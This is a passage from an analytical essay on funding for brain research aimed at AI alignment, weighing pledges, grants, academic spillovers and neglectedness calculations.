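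The table probably misses some small donors, as well as some university researchers who study the brain with safety in mind but work on ordinary grants. A professor's government grant counts if the application states a safety aim. If ten such researchers each had $100,000 a year, they would add $1 million, which is half of the central estimate but still within the range.

### The Astera Institute's pledges

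Astera, a non-profit founded in 2020, has announced spending that could far exceed everything in the table. It promised more than $600 million over a decade for a neuroscience programme led by Doris Tsao, who is known for her work on how the brain recognises faces (Astera, 2025). Her team plans to record activity from large numbers of neurons, work out how the brain combines simple elements into a picture of the world, and test the theory by writing new patterns of activity into the brain.

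Two months later, Astera co-founder Jed McCaleb described over $1 billion in support for a separate division that will design AI systems inspired by the brain. He says its goal is "safe, efficient and aligned AGI" (McCaleb, 2026, *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*). Together, the two pledges average about $160 million a year.

Safety is one of the reasons Astera gives, but it doesn't appear to be the deciding one. The neuroscience programme mainly aims to explain how the brain produces experience, thought and intelligent behaviour. Building and steering AI is one of three uses Astera expects for the results, alongside understanding consciousness and developing better treatments. Safety is a clearer motive for the AI division, since McCaleb cites unsolved alignment problems. But he also cites AI's weakness at long-range planning and its need for huge datasets,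 which would be reasons to fund the work even if alignment were solved. Most of the division's work is also AI engineering rather than brain research.

The strict version of the purpose rule, which counts only money the funder would not have given without the safety aim, therefore excludes both programmes. A looser version that accepts any stated safety aim would include the neuroscience programme, at about $60 million a year. The annual figures are averages of ten-year pledges, and a new laboratory may spend much less at first while it hires people and buys equipment.

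### Neuralink

Neuralink aims to connect people's brains to computers closely enough for humans to merge with AI, and worries about AI's dangers were an explicit motive. Before Astera made its pledges, Neuralink was by far the largest organisation that could claim to be developing neurotechnology for this reason.

Neuralink had raised a total of $363 million as of 2022 and has raised far more since, including a $650 million round announced in June 2025. If the company spent that round over four years, the round alone would provide about $163 million a year, or roughly 80 times the narrow total.

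There are good reasons to leave Neuralink's funding out of the total. The purpose rule applies to the people who provide the money as well as to those who spend it, and investors generally expect a return. Neuralink's early products are medical implants that let paralysed people control computers, which could attract investors with no interest in AI safety. The founders' safety motive is sincere as far as anyone can tell, but that doesn't show that the funding depends on it.

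It is also doubtful that merging with AI is a form of alignment. A fast connection between a person and an AI system might help the person supervise it, but it might equally give a badly aligned system a more direct way to influence the person. Neuralink could achieve everything it plans without learning how to make an AI system do what its users intend.

An estimator who still wants to include Neuralink should list its spending separately. Otherwise, readers will think that dozens of laboratories are working on brain-based alignment, when most of the money pays for one company's surgical robots, implants and clinical trials.

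### Open Philanthropy's grants to Ed Boyden

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has long been the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. It gave about $6 million in 2016 and 2018 to the laboratory of Ed Boyden, an MIT neuroscientist who develops tools for observing and controlling neurons. Someone who classified grants by the funder's reputation would count all of it as safety spending.

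The grants don't appear to have had a safety motive. Open Philanthropy also funds scientific research for its own sake and for its health benefits, and better tools for neuroscience fit those aims. Under the purpose rule, the entry is therefore zero unless the grant documents show a safety motive.

The dates of the grants also matter. If the researchers spent the money over six years, the grants came to $1 million a year and ended long before 2026. Including them would raise a total for 2018 but should not change the current one. The Foresight Institute lists Isaak Freeman, a researcher in Boyden's laboratory, among its neurotechnology grantees, so the current total includes some money for that laboratory even though it excludes the earlier grants.

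### Marblestone and Payne's proposal

Marblestone and Payne, in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* (2025), asked the US Congress to pay for wiring maps of five small-mammal brains. They chose animals with contrasting social lives: a male and a female mouse, a prairie vole (which forms lasting pairs), a territorial tree shrew and a naked mole-rat (which lives in highly cooperative colonies). Circuits that differ between these animals might show how brains produce different social drives, and AI developers could try to copy the useful ones.

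The budget is $150 million over five years, or $30 million a year through the National Science Foundation. About $50 million would buy microscopes, robots and data storage, and the other $100 million would pay for staff, materials and computing. The project would deliver a complete map of a male mouse brain by the end of the second year, label reward circuits in the third and map three more species in the fourth.

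The stated purpose would qualify at least in part, because Marblestone and Payne put alignment first, though they also expect benefits for psychiatric drugs and energy-efficient computer chips. But this is a request, so it adds nothing to current spending. A forecast of future spending could include the requested amount multiplied by the chance that Congress agrees. A 10% chance, for example, would add an expected $3 million a year, which is more than the central estimate of all current spending.

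In their proposal, Marblestone and Payne also argue that this work is neglected because companies won't pay for a map that anyone can use, and university laboratories can't easily assign dozens of engineers to one five-year goal. Both points are plausible, but Marblestone co-founded Convergent Research, which creates organisations like the one he proposes, and Payne leads E11 Bio, whose methods the project would use.

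### How much each case changes the total

The first row below is the central estimate of $2 million. Each later row adds one entry to that estimate, except the last, which adds three.

| What the estimator includes | Total, $ million a year | Neglectedness score |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow total only | 2 | 9.4 |
| Plus Boyden's grants, as if they were still running | 3 | 9.0 |
| Plus Marblestone and Payne's proposal, as if Congress had agreed | 32 | 7.0 |
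| Plus Astera's neuroscience pledge | 62 | 6.4 |
| Plus Neuralink, with the 2025 round spread over four years | 165 | 5.6 |
| Plus Neuralink, Astera's neuroscience pledge and the proposal | 255 | 5.2 |

Boyden's grants barely change the neglectedness score, so establishing Open Philanthropy's motives isn't worth much time. Including Neuralink lowers the score by 3.8 points, close to the four-point difference that 80,000 Hours treats as reasonably strong evidence that one problem beats another. Adding this one company could therefore make a highly neglected field look ordinary, even if the estimator has found no new alignment research.

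For most purposes, it is best to report $2 million as the total and list Astera and Neuralink separately below it. Astera deserves closer attention over the next few years. If it publishes research plans that include experiments on, say, how brains keep goals stable, some of its budget would meet even the strict test.

### Comparison with all AI safety funding

A total for all AI safety work also depends on definitions. Adding the main philanthropic funds to estimates for companies, universities and individual donors gives roughly $130 million a year for 2022 and 2023, after removing transfers between funds. Open Philanthropy gave $73 million of this in 2022. By this estimate, the safety teams at the AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Conjecture had 25 to 95 people and cost about $32 million a year.

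That count is out of date, mainly because the largest AI companies have grown so much. If companies now employ 500 people on safety at $600,000 each, including computing and other costs, they spend $300 million a year. Adding about $100 million for the other funders and a small amount for the UK's Alignment Project gives a little over $400 million. The figure of 500 staff is an assumption, and the true total could easily be $200 million or $1 billion, depending on whether it includes work such as preventing ordinary misuse.

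If spending on AI safety is $400 million, safety-motivated brain research receives about 0.5% as much. Combining the extremes of both ranges gives a figure between 0.07% and 3%.

Narrower comparisons make the share look larger. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put Open Philanthropy's grants for technical alignment and oversight at around $12 million in 2024. Transformer is a news site that gets most of its money from Open Philanthropy. The $73 million figure for the funder's AI safety budget also covered things such as policy research and training for newcomers, so the lower figure doesn't mean the budget was cut. The $2 million for brain research is equivalent to a sixth of the $12 million.

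The AI Safety Fund, an industry fund, awarded more than $5 million to 11 projects in a single round of grants, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The projects included monitors to detect scheming by AI agents and a tool to spot disguised biological threats. The round was more than twice the central estimate of what all funders combined spend in a year on safety-motivated brain research.

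## Weighting research done for other reasons

NIH spends $10.5 billion a year on neuroscience grants, about 5,000 times the $2 million that funders spend on brain research motivated by AI safety. If each NIH dollar gets a relevance weight of 0.02%, NIH already contributes as much to alignment as all the safety-motivated funders combined. At a weight of 1%, it contributes about fifty times as much.

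Nobody appears to have measured this weight for neuroscience. But AI safety researchers have argued in some detail about a similar weight for academic AI research, and much of that argument applies here too.

### Leech's model of academic AI research

Counts of AI safety researchers tend to leave out academics who work on closely related problems. In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020), Gavin Leech tried to estimate what those academics contribute. One of his examples is robustness. An AI system that breaks whenever its input contains noise is unsafe, but it also works badly, so even researchers who never think about catastrophic risks try to fix it.

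Leech put the number of academic computer scientists working on AI at 84,000 to 103,000. He then proposed a formula for the share of their work that helps with long-term safety, meaning the control of artificial general intelligence (AGI):

SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

- SR is the safety-relevant share of academic AI research.
- C is the share of AI research that aims to make systems more capable.
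- S is the share that aims at short-term safety, meaning the safety of today's systems.
- CS is the share of capabilities research that overlaps with short-term safety.
- SL is the share of short-term safety research that overlaps with long-term safety.

Leech kept his own inputs in an online model and urged readers to substitute theirs. For illustration, let C be 80%, S 5%, CS 5% and SL 10%:

SR = (0.8 × 0.05 × 0.1) + (0.05 × 0.1) = 0.004 + 0.005 = 0.9%

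On these inputs, academia does as much safety-relevant work as 756 to 927 full-time researchers. Leech then discounted this by 80%, assuming that each unit of this work achieves a fifth as much as one explicitly about AGI. That leaves the equivalent of 151 to 185 safety researchers. For comparison, he cited a review of the field in 2019 that covered about 110 AI researchers, most of them effective altruists or close to the movement.

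Leech concluded that academics contribute to AI safety on at least the same order of magnitude as people who work on it deliberately. He was confident that the contribution was notable but had little confidence in his specific numbers. He meant the estimate as a lower bound, so he left out companies, non-technical fields and the best-known university institutes for AI safety. He also doubted that the estimate should change the priority of AI safety, which still received very little investment compared with its importance and with investment in AI capabilities.

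SL multiplies both halves of the formula, so doubling it doubles the result. Leech acknowledges that if today's systems and AGI have different kinds of problems, SL is close to zero and the academic contribution almost vanishes. His formula also assumes that capabilities research which happens to make today's systems safer is as likely to help with AGI as research that aims at safety. That seems generous, since someone trying to raise a test score will usually stop once the score goes up.

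Leech's numbers are out of date. Leech cited a report suggesting that commercial AI research was about a tenth the size of academic research, measured by papers. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* observes that AI companies and well-resourced non-profits now do a growing share of the work of making models safe. Deliberate work on AI safety has also grown. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) counts the equivalent of 489 full-time staff at 45 organisations that do only non-technical work, such as policy and advocacy. The formula still works with new inputs, but Leech's comparison is too old to describe AI safety today.

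### How much is lost without the motive

Most of the replies to Leech concerned his 80% discount. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, commented beneath Leech's essay that the discount should probably be larger. He thought alignment required focused attention, and that people with other goals would rarely help with its core problems. He gave about a 30% chance that Leech was roughly right about the relative contributions.

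Shlegeris suggested inferring the discount from what each group had achieved. He thought safety-focused researchers did about 70% of the work, weighted by value. If 110 of them did 70%, the academics' 30% was worth the output of about 47 safety-focused researchers. There are roughly 840 academics in the middle of the illustrative range, so each would count as 0.056 of a safety-focused researcher, and the discount would be about 94%.

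The same 70% would fit Leech's discount if only 235 academics were doing relevant work. So knowing how much academia has contributed isn't enough to tell whether many academics each help a little or a few each help a lot. This doesn't matter for a spending total, which depends only on the number of academics multiplied by how much each helps.

Another commenter, who signed as Vojta, asked how much less useful research on a relevant topic is when the researcher doesn't know that AI might pose an existential risk. He thought it might be only 10% less useful, but he would not have been too surprised by 98%. He added that a large loss would mean people could gain a great deal by persuading academics to do the work for the right reasons, so it would be no reason to ignore academia.

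Leech accepted much of this. He said he had used a headcount because it was relatively easy, and that weighting work by value would clearly be better. He suggested that the disagreement might come from his assumption that general AI research skills transfer fairly well to alignment. In a later comment he wrote that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound", and that the model could become extremely useful if anyone replaced the headcount with some measure of progress on the real problem.

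Estimates in dollars vary just as much. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, which cites Leech's argument, puts academia's yearly contribution to AI safety at $220,000 if only academics in the effective altruism movement count, and at up to $64 million if other academics are included. Its best estimate is about $1 million. The high figure is 290 times the low one, a difference of 4.9 points on 80,000 Hours' neglectedness scale.

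For neuroscience, losses of 10% and 98% could both be right, because the motive matters more for some kinds of work than for others. A wiring map of the mouse hypothalamus contains the same cells and connections whoever paid for it. Its makers might have chosen a different species or region if they had been working on alignment, but the map keeps most of its value. In an addiction study, though, the researchers choose the drug, the task and the comparison group to learn about relapse. Someone interested in social drives would have offered the rats company instead of cocaine, and later analysis can't add that condition to the data.

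One commenter made a similar distinction for AI, between improving the wider field and working on the problem itself. General theories, tools and good practices help with any nearby problem, but he doubted that they would solve a hard one that the field wasn't aiming at. He also expected the discount to grow over time, because a growing field branches in more directions and a smaller share of it stays close to alignment. If neuroscience behaves this way, a weight based on its past contributions will be too high for the grants that NIH is making now.

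### A three-factor weight for neuroscience

Leech's approach needs some changes before it fits brain research. His academics already work on AI, whereas a neuroscientist's result has to pass through someone else's hands before it affects an AI system. The passage takes time. A simple version has three factors:

relevance weight = share × usefulness × timing

Share is the fraction of the category's money that pays for research relevant to an alignment question. Usefulness is how much a dollar of that research achieves for alignment compared with a dollar of purposeful work. Timing is the chance that the results arrive soon enough to matter.

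The inputs below are illustrative. The example assumes that 5% of NIH's neuroscience money funds research relevant to an alignment question, that the usefulness of this research is 0.2 (Leech's discount), and that its chance of arriving in time is 0.3. The weight is then 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.3%, so the $10.5 billion counts as $31.5 million of direct effort. The table varies only the usefulness, using the two ends of Vojta's range, and adds the $2 million of direct effort to get effective effort.

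| Usefulness | Relevance weight | NIH neuroscience counts as | Effective effort | Neglectedness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.03% | $3 million | $5 million | 8.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.3% | $31.5 million | $33.5 million | 6.9 |
| 0.9 | 1.35% | $142 million | $144 million | 5.7 |

Counting only direct effort gives a score of 9.4. Even the most sceptical assumptions in the table lower the score by 0.8 points, and the most generous lower it by 3.7. Including neuroscience that other funders support would lower the scores a little further.

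The same people should estimate both share and usefulness, for the same set of grants, because both numbers depend on how strictly the grants are coded. A strict coder might accept only 2% of the money as touching an alignment question, with an average usefulness of perhaps 0.5. A lenient coder might accept 20%, with an average usefulness of 0.05. Both products are 1%, the same as in the example. But combining the strict coder's share with the lenient coder's usefulness would give 0.1%, which undercounts the indirect effort tenfold.

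Multiplying averages can also mislead when the most useful research is the slowest. For example, half of the relevant money might go to mapping social circuits, with a usefulness of 0.38 but only a 5% chance of arriving in time, and the other half to comparing brains with AI models, with a usefulness of 0.02 and a 55% chance. The averages are still 0.2 and 0.3, but multiplying usefulness by timing for each half separately reduces the $31.5 million to about $8 million. It is safer to calculate a weight for each line of research and add up the results.

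Another problem is that the formula can't produce a negative number. One of Leech's critics argued that nearly all safety-focused research advances safety more than capabilities, while most academic AI research seems neutral or favours capabilities. Some neuroscience could likewise speed up the development of powerful AI without making it safer. Anyone worried about this should estimate the harm separately, because lowering the usefulness factor slightly would hide the disagreement and still count every grant as at least a little helpful.

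### Whether results arrive in time

Leech warned that his conclusion was extremely sensitive to forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Slow academic work hardly matters if AGI is very close, but if it is a century away, academics could make a substantial difference even if they were very inefficient.

For brain research, "in time" means before developers settle how advanced AI systems will pursue goals. Take a laboratory that needs five years to record and publish its data, followed by three years in which alignment researchers find the data and build something with it. The result is useful only if the window is still open after eight years. If the window has the same chance of closing each year, then:

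timing = (1 − yearly chance of closing) ^ (years until use)

| Yearly chance that the window closes | Still open after 3 years | Still open after 8 years | NIH neuroscience counts as, with an 8-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 66% | $70 million |
| 14% | 64% | 30% | $31 million |
| 30% | 34% | 6% | $6 million |

The middle row is close to the factor of 0.3 in the earlier example. It corresponds to an even chance that the window closes within about four and a half years. Someone who expects AGI in two or three years should use roughly the bottom row, and someone who expects it in the 2040s should use a figure higher than the top row's.

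Shorter delays help most when the window is likely to close soon. If the window has a 30% chance of closing each year, cutting the delay from eight years to three makes a result about six times as likely to arrive in time. If the yearly chance is 5%, the same cut makes it only 1.3 times as likely. Publishing recordings as soon as they are clean, rather than after the last paper, could therefore raise a grant's weight without changing the experiment.

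Direct, safety-motivated brain research can also arrive too late, but a timing factor of 0.3 assumes it is certain to arrive in time. If it takes three years to have an effect and the window has a 14% chance of closing each year, it has a 64% chance of arriving in time. The timing factor for the NIH grants should then be 0.30 ÷ 0.64, or 0.47, so they count as $49 million instead of $31 million. If direct and indirect research take equally long, timing doesn't affect the weight, and the grants count as $105 million. A forecast of early AGI would still make both kinds of research less valuable, but it would not make one more neglected relative to the other.

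Alignment researchers can read already published neuroscience results without that delay. But earlier budgets paid for these results, so they don't count toward this year's spending, even though they affect how much is left to discover.

### Reading a sample of grants

Share is the easiest factor to measure, because an estimator can read grants and count them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* did this for AI research at the US National Science Foundation (NSF). It searched the awards of NSF's computer science directorate for terms such as "machine learning" and found about 1,000 grants for each fiscal year from 2018 to 2022. It then drew 100 at random from each year, read the titles and abstracts, removed those that weren't about AI and sorted the rest by main aim.

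In a typical year, 10% to 15% of the AI funding in the sample went to grants whose main aim was "trustworthy AI", defined as work on robustness, interpretability, fairness and privacy. Robustness was usually the largest part, at about 6%. Including grants with trustworthiness as a secondary aim raised the total to roughly 18%. NSF's dedicated programmes for such research came to only around $20 million a year out of nearly $800 million for AI, or 2.5%. Reading abstracts therefore identified four to six times as much of this research as counting only the dedicated programmes would, though the comparison is rough because the sample covered one directorate.

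The researchers warn that many of their classifications were judgement calls based on titles and abstracts alone. A large share is also weak evidence of usefulness. One commenter on Leech's essay, who had surveyed methods for explaining AI decisions, believed that over 90% of research on the subject had very little value for understanding how the models work.

An estimator could read 500 neuroscience grants in the same way, choosing each with probability proportional to its cost. If 25 touched an alignment question, the share would be 5%, with a 95% interval from about 3.4% to 7.3%. With the other two factors unchanged, NIH's neuroscience would count as $21 million to $46 million. This range is twofold, while Vojta's doubts about usefulness produce a 45-fold range. After reading 500 grants, the estimator would therefore do better to study usefulness than to read another 500.

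### Tracing citations

A citation study could estimate the whole weight at once. Researchers would collect alignment papers, identify the neuroscience they cite, read each citing sentence to see whether the paper relied on the result, and find the grants acknowledged in the neuroscience papers. They would do the same for brain research with a stated safety aim, then compare how often alignment papers relied on each kind of research per dollar of funding.

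Suppose alignment papers made 250 real uses of NIH-funded results that cost $50 billion to produce, and 10 of safety-motivated results that cost $10 million. NIH's grants would have produced 0.005 uses per million dollars, and the safety-motivated grants one use per million. The relevance weight would be the ratio of these rates, 0.5%, so $10.5 billion would count as $52.5 million.

No published study seems to have traced alignment papers to neuroscience grants, but several have done parts of the job for other fields:

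- Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2023), in *We are Who We Cite*, followed about 3.1 million citations from some 77,000 papers on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Their index of how widely the papers drew on other fields fell from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022, the lowest value on record.
- *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) assembled 6,442 papers on AI safety and AI ethics from twelve major conferences. The network was 83.1% homophilous, meaning that researchers mostly stayed within their own camp, and a handful of authors and papers held the two sides together. Someone could use a similar collection as the starting point for a trace to neuroscience.
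- *A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience* (2025) measured influence in the opposite direction. It found that AI-related papers have generally spread less widely within neuroscience than other papers have since the 1990s.

If alignment papers cite other fields as rarely as research on language processing does, tracing their citations will turn up few to neuroscience. That could mean neuroscience has little to offer, or only that alignment researchers seldom read it. These explanations have opposite implications for a funder, who can't tell from the number of citations which is right.

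Citations also miss relevant work that nobody has connected yet. Méndez Isla, Mauro and Kozlowski (2025), in *Comparing Retrieval Strategies to Capture Interdisciplinary Scientific Research*, tested four ways of finding papers that join neuroscience and computer science, two based on keywords and two on patterns of citations and references. The keyword searches were better at both finding relevant papers and leaving out irrelevant ones. Citations can still help estimate a weight, because keywords can't show whether anyone relied on a result. But an estimator should compare the citation trace with a keyword search, and read any promising neuroscience that appears only in the search.

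The trace can also miss uses at intermediate steps. An alignment researcher may cite a review by Mineault and colleagues instead of papers from the forty laboratories behind it, so the trace has to follow the review's references too. Many alignment researchers publish on forums, where posts may link to a talk or a podcast and list no grants. Double counting is also possible, because a neuroscience paper often lists several grants, and crediting each with a full use would count the same result several times.

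Checking for real use also takes a lot of reading. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a literature review, cites seven works that suggest using psychology, neuropsychology or cognitive science to understand values. A coder would have to read all seven to find out whether any built something from a particular experiment.

### Asking experts

Experts can assess grants that are too recent to have been cited. Comparing projects is easier for them than giving a relevance weight directly, which is unlikely to work because few people have a feel for the difference between 0.1% and 1%. The estimator can describe a real NIH grant and a safety-motivated project costing $100,000, then ask how large the NIH grant would have to be to help alignment as much. An answer of $5 million implies a weight of 2%.

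Each expert should answer alone and write down their reasons before seeing anyone else's. Some comparisons should overlap so the estimator can check that each expert is consistent. An expert who thinks grant A is worth twice as much as grant B, and B three times as much as C, should also think A is worth about six times as much as C.

The method of averaging matters when experts disagree as widely as Leech's readers did. If three of them put usefulness at 0.02, 0.2 and 0.9, the ordinary average is 0.37, and NIH's neuroscience counts as $59 million. The geometric mean, which is the cube root of the three numbers multiplied together, is 0.15, and the total falls to $24 million. The most optimistic expert has the most influence on the ordinary average. The geometric mean is the more natural choice for a neglectedness score because it gives equal weight to equal ratios, as 80,000 Hours' logarithmic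 scale does, but readers should also see the three answers.

Experts' interests can also bias their judgment. Leech disclosed that he was a doctoral student, because an academic might want to believe that academia helps. People at safety organisations have the opposite incentive, and a neuroscientist hoping for new grants may overrate the relevance of the whole field. Few people know both alignment and, say, hypothalamic circuits well enough to judge, and most of those who do have already decided that the combination is promising. The panel should therefore include some alignment researchers who looked at neuroscience and gave up on it.

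### Looking back at past contributions

Another approach is to list the ideas that alignment researchers rely on and trace where each came from. Leech did a quick version of this to check his model. He named nine academic contributions, including inverse reinforcement learning, adversarial training (training a model on inputs designed to fool it) and mathematical measures of how much control an agent has over its surroundings. He compared them with about 50 paper-sized pieces of safety-focused work from 2019 alone, and judged two of those pieces more significant than anything on his academic list.

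Shlegeris thought this undermined Leech's case, since academia had taken two decades to produce nine contributions and the safety researchers had surpassed that in a year. Leech replied that the nine were just things he had come across, so there were probably many more. He said a proper catalogue of alignment insights would be wonderful but that he hadn't had time to make one.

A catalogue for neuroscience would need another column for what would have happened anyway. The dopamine recordings deserve little credit for the reward prediction error in AI, since Sutton and Barto formalised it independently. The methods that interpretability researchers borrowed from studies of the visual cortex may deserve more, unless someone would soon have reinvented them. A catalogue compiled in hindsight also over-represents ideas that succeeded, so an estimate of return per dollar has to include the cost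 of all the research that led nowhere, which for neuroscience runs to many billions.

Steven Byrnes is one of the few people who have spent years turning other people's neuroscience into alignment research. At the start of 2025, he had just published a sketch of how human social instincts might work in the brain, which he regarded as huge progress. He writes in *My AGI safety research*, his review of that year, that he then "sensed diminishing returns" from puzzling over neuroscience and decided to apply what he already knew to the alignment problem. He apparently needed time to use existing neuroscience more than he needed new findings, which suggests giving further neuroscience a low weight. However, he was describing the returns from his own study of the brain, and an experiment designed to test his sketch could still be very valuable to him. An NIH laboratory would run such an experiment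 only if it also served some medical or scientific purpose.

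## From the count to the value of another dollar

To get from a spending total to the value of the next dollar, a funder has to assume how quickly returns diminish. The three-factor method's assumption, that each doubling achieves about as much as the last, is called logarithmic returns:

progress = k × ln(effective effort)

marginal value = k ÷ effective effort

The constant k sets how much progress a given percentage increase brings. Under this rule, a dollar achieves ten times as much in a field a tenth of the size.

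Cotton-Barratt, who developed the quantitative version of the three-factor method, argues that this pattern should be common in fields made up of many different problems. Some problems take far more resources to solve than others, and people tend to solve the easier ones first. If so, a field whose resources grow exponentially should progress at a steady pace. US drug approvals seem to fit this prediction: the number of newly approved drugs has followed a roughly straight line while resources have grown exponentially. Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that a shortage of easy targets may not fully explain the trend.

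The argument also applies to single problems of unknown difficulty, such as writing down a concrete description of human values, one of Cotton-Barratt's examples. Suppose the task is equally likely to cost $1 to $2 million, $2 to $4 million, or $4 to $8 million. Each doubling of the budget then adds the same amount to the chance of success.

### How far each count lowers the marginal value

The table applies this rule to the weights from the earlier example. One column uses $20 million of direct effort, a total a funder might get with a looser purpose rule, and the others use the narrow total of $2 million. Each figure is the value of the next dollar as a fraction of its value if only direct effort counted.

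| Relevance weight | NIH neuroscience counts as | $20 million direct, logarithmic returns | $2 million direct, logarithmic returns | $2 million direct, square-root returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.03% | $3.15 million | 0.86 | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| 0.3% | $31.5 million | 0.39 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| 1.35% | $142 million | 0.12 | 0.014 | 0.12 |
| 100% | $10.5 billion | 0.002 | 0.0002 | 0.014 |

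If direct effort is $20 million, a relevance weight of 0.19% ($20 million ÷ $10.5 billion) makes indirect effort equal to direct effort, and counting it halves the marginal value. If direct effort is $2 million, a weight of only 0.019% has the same effect. The less direct effort a field receives, the more its apparent neglectedness depends on the relevance weight.

But the amount of direct effort matters less once indirect effort dominates. At a weight of 0.3%, effective effort is $51.5 million if direct effort is $20 million and $33.5 million if it is $2 million. A tenfold disagreement about direct effort therefore changes the estimate of effective effort by a factor of only about 1.5.

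The last column allows for slower diminishing returns. Cotton-Barratt expects the logarithmic rule to fail at the very start and end of a field. He cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler in which the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with its square root in young ones. Under square-root returns, a field has to become a hundred times larger before another dollar achieves a tenth as much. Safety-relevant neuroscience is young enough for this to be plausible, though the number of first-rate contributors is an uncertain measure of progress.

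The essay *Against neglectedness* recommends estimating the curve from each field's history rather than assuming one. That would be hard for safety-relevant neuroscience, which has only a few years of small grants and no agreed measure of progress.

### Why solvability has to change with the count

The table can mislead because it changes the total while holding k fixed. Solvability depends on what a 1% increase in resources achieves. If the estimator changes which resources count, a 1% increase becomes a different amount of money, so solvability has to change too.

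Let D be direct effort, I indirect effort and w its relevance weight. Raising direct effort by 1% raises effective effort by only D ÷ (D + wI) percent. Someone who counts direct effort alone therefore gets:

solvability × neglectedness = [k × D ÷ (D + wI)] × [1 ÷ D] = k ÷ (D + wI)

Someone who counts effective effort gets:

solvability × neglectedness = k × [1 ÷ (D + wI)] = k ÷ (D + wI)

The total cancels, and both people reach the same marginal value.

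For example, suppose that direct effort is $2 million, effective effort is $33.5 million, and a 1% increase in effective effort would solve 0.01% of the problem. An extra $100,000 raises effective effort by about 0.3%, so it solves about 0.003% of the problem. The same $100,000 raises direct effort by 5%. Each 1% increase in direct effort is $20,000, which solves about 0.0006% of the problem, so the 5% increase also solves about 0.003%.

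The next table converts this example into scores on 80,000 Hours' scale, where a problem scores 4 for solvability if doubling the resources would solve 1% of it, and 2 if doubling would solve 0.1%.

| Total used for neglectedness | Total used for solvability | Neglectedness | Solvability | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $2 million | 9.40 | 1.55 | 10.95 |
| $33.5 million | $33.5 million | 6.95 | 4.00 | 10.95 |
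| $2 million | $33.5 million | 9.40 | 4.00 | 13.40 |
| $33.5 million | $2 million | 6.95 | 1.55 | 8.50 |

Both consistent pairs give the same sum. Combining the small total with the solvability of the large one makes the field look 17 times better than it is. The opposite mistake makes it look 17 times worse, because it counts NIH's contribution twice, in the larger total and in the low solvability score.

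80,000 Hours relies on this cancellation when it counts only direct effort and accounts for indirect effort under solvability. Its guide adds that an estimator who uses a weighted total instead should get roughly the same answer, provided they use that total for both neglectedness and solvability. The organisation used to include resources that might help by accident, but *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* reports that it stopped in 2017 because this was impractical.

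Whether the first table applies depends on how the funder estimated k. Suppose they estimated how quickly total effort from all sources would solve the problem, then discovered that NIH was contributing the equivalent of $31.5 million. They should multiply their estimate of the marginal value by 0.06. But if they asked experts what another $2 million a year of safety-motivated research would achieve, the experts probably took existing neuroscience into account, so the funder shouldn't lower that answer because of NIH's budget.

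Solvability scores for research usually come from judgement, so an estimator should state the spending total in the question. An expert who hears only "if resources doubled" might think NIH's budget would double too. The estimator could instead ask, "If safety-motivated spending rose from $2 million to $4 million a year and NIH's budget stayed the same, how much more of the problem would we solve?"

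### Comparing spillovers across causes

Other problems also benefit from work that people do for different reasons. Ben Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, made this point in a comment on Leech's essay *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*. He agreed that academics contribute, but argued that this should lower AI safety's rank among causes only if AI safety receives more of this spillover than the others do.

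Suppose brain research for alignment receives $2 million of direct effort and another cause receives $100 million. By direct effort alone, the brain research is 50 times as neglected. If including indirect effort multiplies both totals by 16.75, they become $33.5 million and $1,675 million, and the ratio is still 50. But if each cause receives $31.5 million of indirect effort, the totals are $33.5 million and $131.5 million, and the ratio falls to about four.

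Todd expected the second pattern to be common, because a given amount of spillover matters more to a cause that looks very small. He thought it probably made AI safety look less neglected relative to climate change, but perhaps not relative to research on which global problems deserve priority, a field that is also tiny. He concluded that extremely neglected causes are generally less good than they first seem. Brain research for alignment is smaller still, so his warning applies to it more strongly.

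Another commenter thought that adjacent research might not matter much, since people could point to it in nearly any field. They wrote that it would be strange to cite the many academics who study animals as evidence that animal welfare isn't neglected. The comparison is useful because zoologists can show which animals feel pain without improving conditions on farms. Similarly, many researchers can study motivation and describe a social drive without anyone testing it in an AI system.

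Leech accepted that uniform spillovers would leave the ranking of causes unchanged, but he thought the absolute amount still mattered to people planning safety work, who need to know whether thousands of capable researchers are about to join them. For example, an alignment group might reasonably build its own recording laboratory if nobody else will collect the data it needs, but it should hire analysts instead if NIH's grantees will publish similar recordings next year.

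### When neuroscience raises the value of safety money

In the formula for effective effort, D + wI, indirect effort counts as a weaker version of direct effort, so enough of one can replace the other. Economists call such inputs substitutes. Suppose a safety donor pays a laboratory $500,000 to record which cells in a mouse's hypothalamus respond when the animal rejoins its companions, and NIH pays another laboratory to make nearly the same recordings for a study of loneliness and depression. The second recordings would help confirm the first, but would add much less than they would have without the first.

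Other inputs are complements, meaning each makes the other more useful. Suppose the donor instead pays a neuroscientist and a machine learning engineer $300,000 to turn published recordings into a reward function and test whether simulated agents trained on it help one another. They can't start without the recordings, and more recordings from other laboratories give them more data to use.

The forum post *When causes multiply* models complements with the Cobb-Douglas function, which economists first used to describe how labour and capital produce goods. Leaving out a constant, the version for this case is:

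output = D^a × I^b

A 1% increase in direct effort raises output by a%, and a 1% increase in indirect effort raises it by b%. If progress grows with the logarithm of output:

progress = k × (a × ln D + b × ln I)

marginal value of direct effort = k × a ÷ D

Indirect effort does not appear in the second line, so the next safety dollar would be worth the same whether NIH spent $1 billion or $10 billion on neuroscience. If progress instead grows in proportion to output, more indirect effort raises the value of the next safety dollar. With a and b both at 0.5, quadrupling indirect effort doubles that value.

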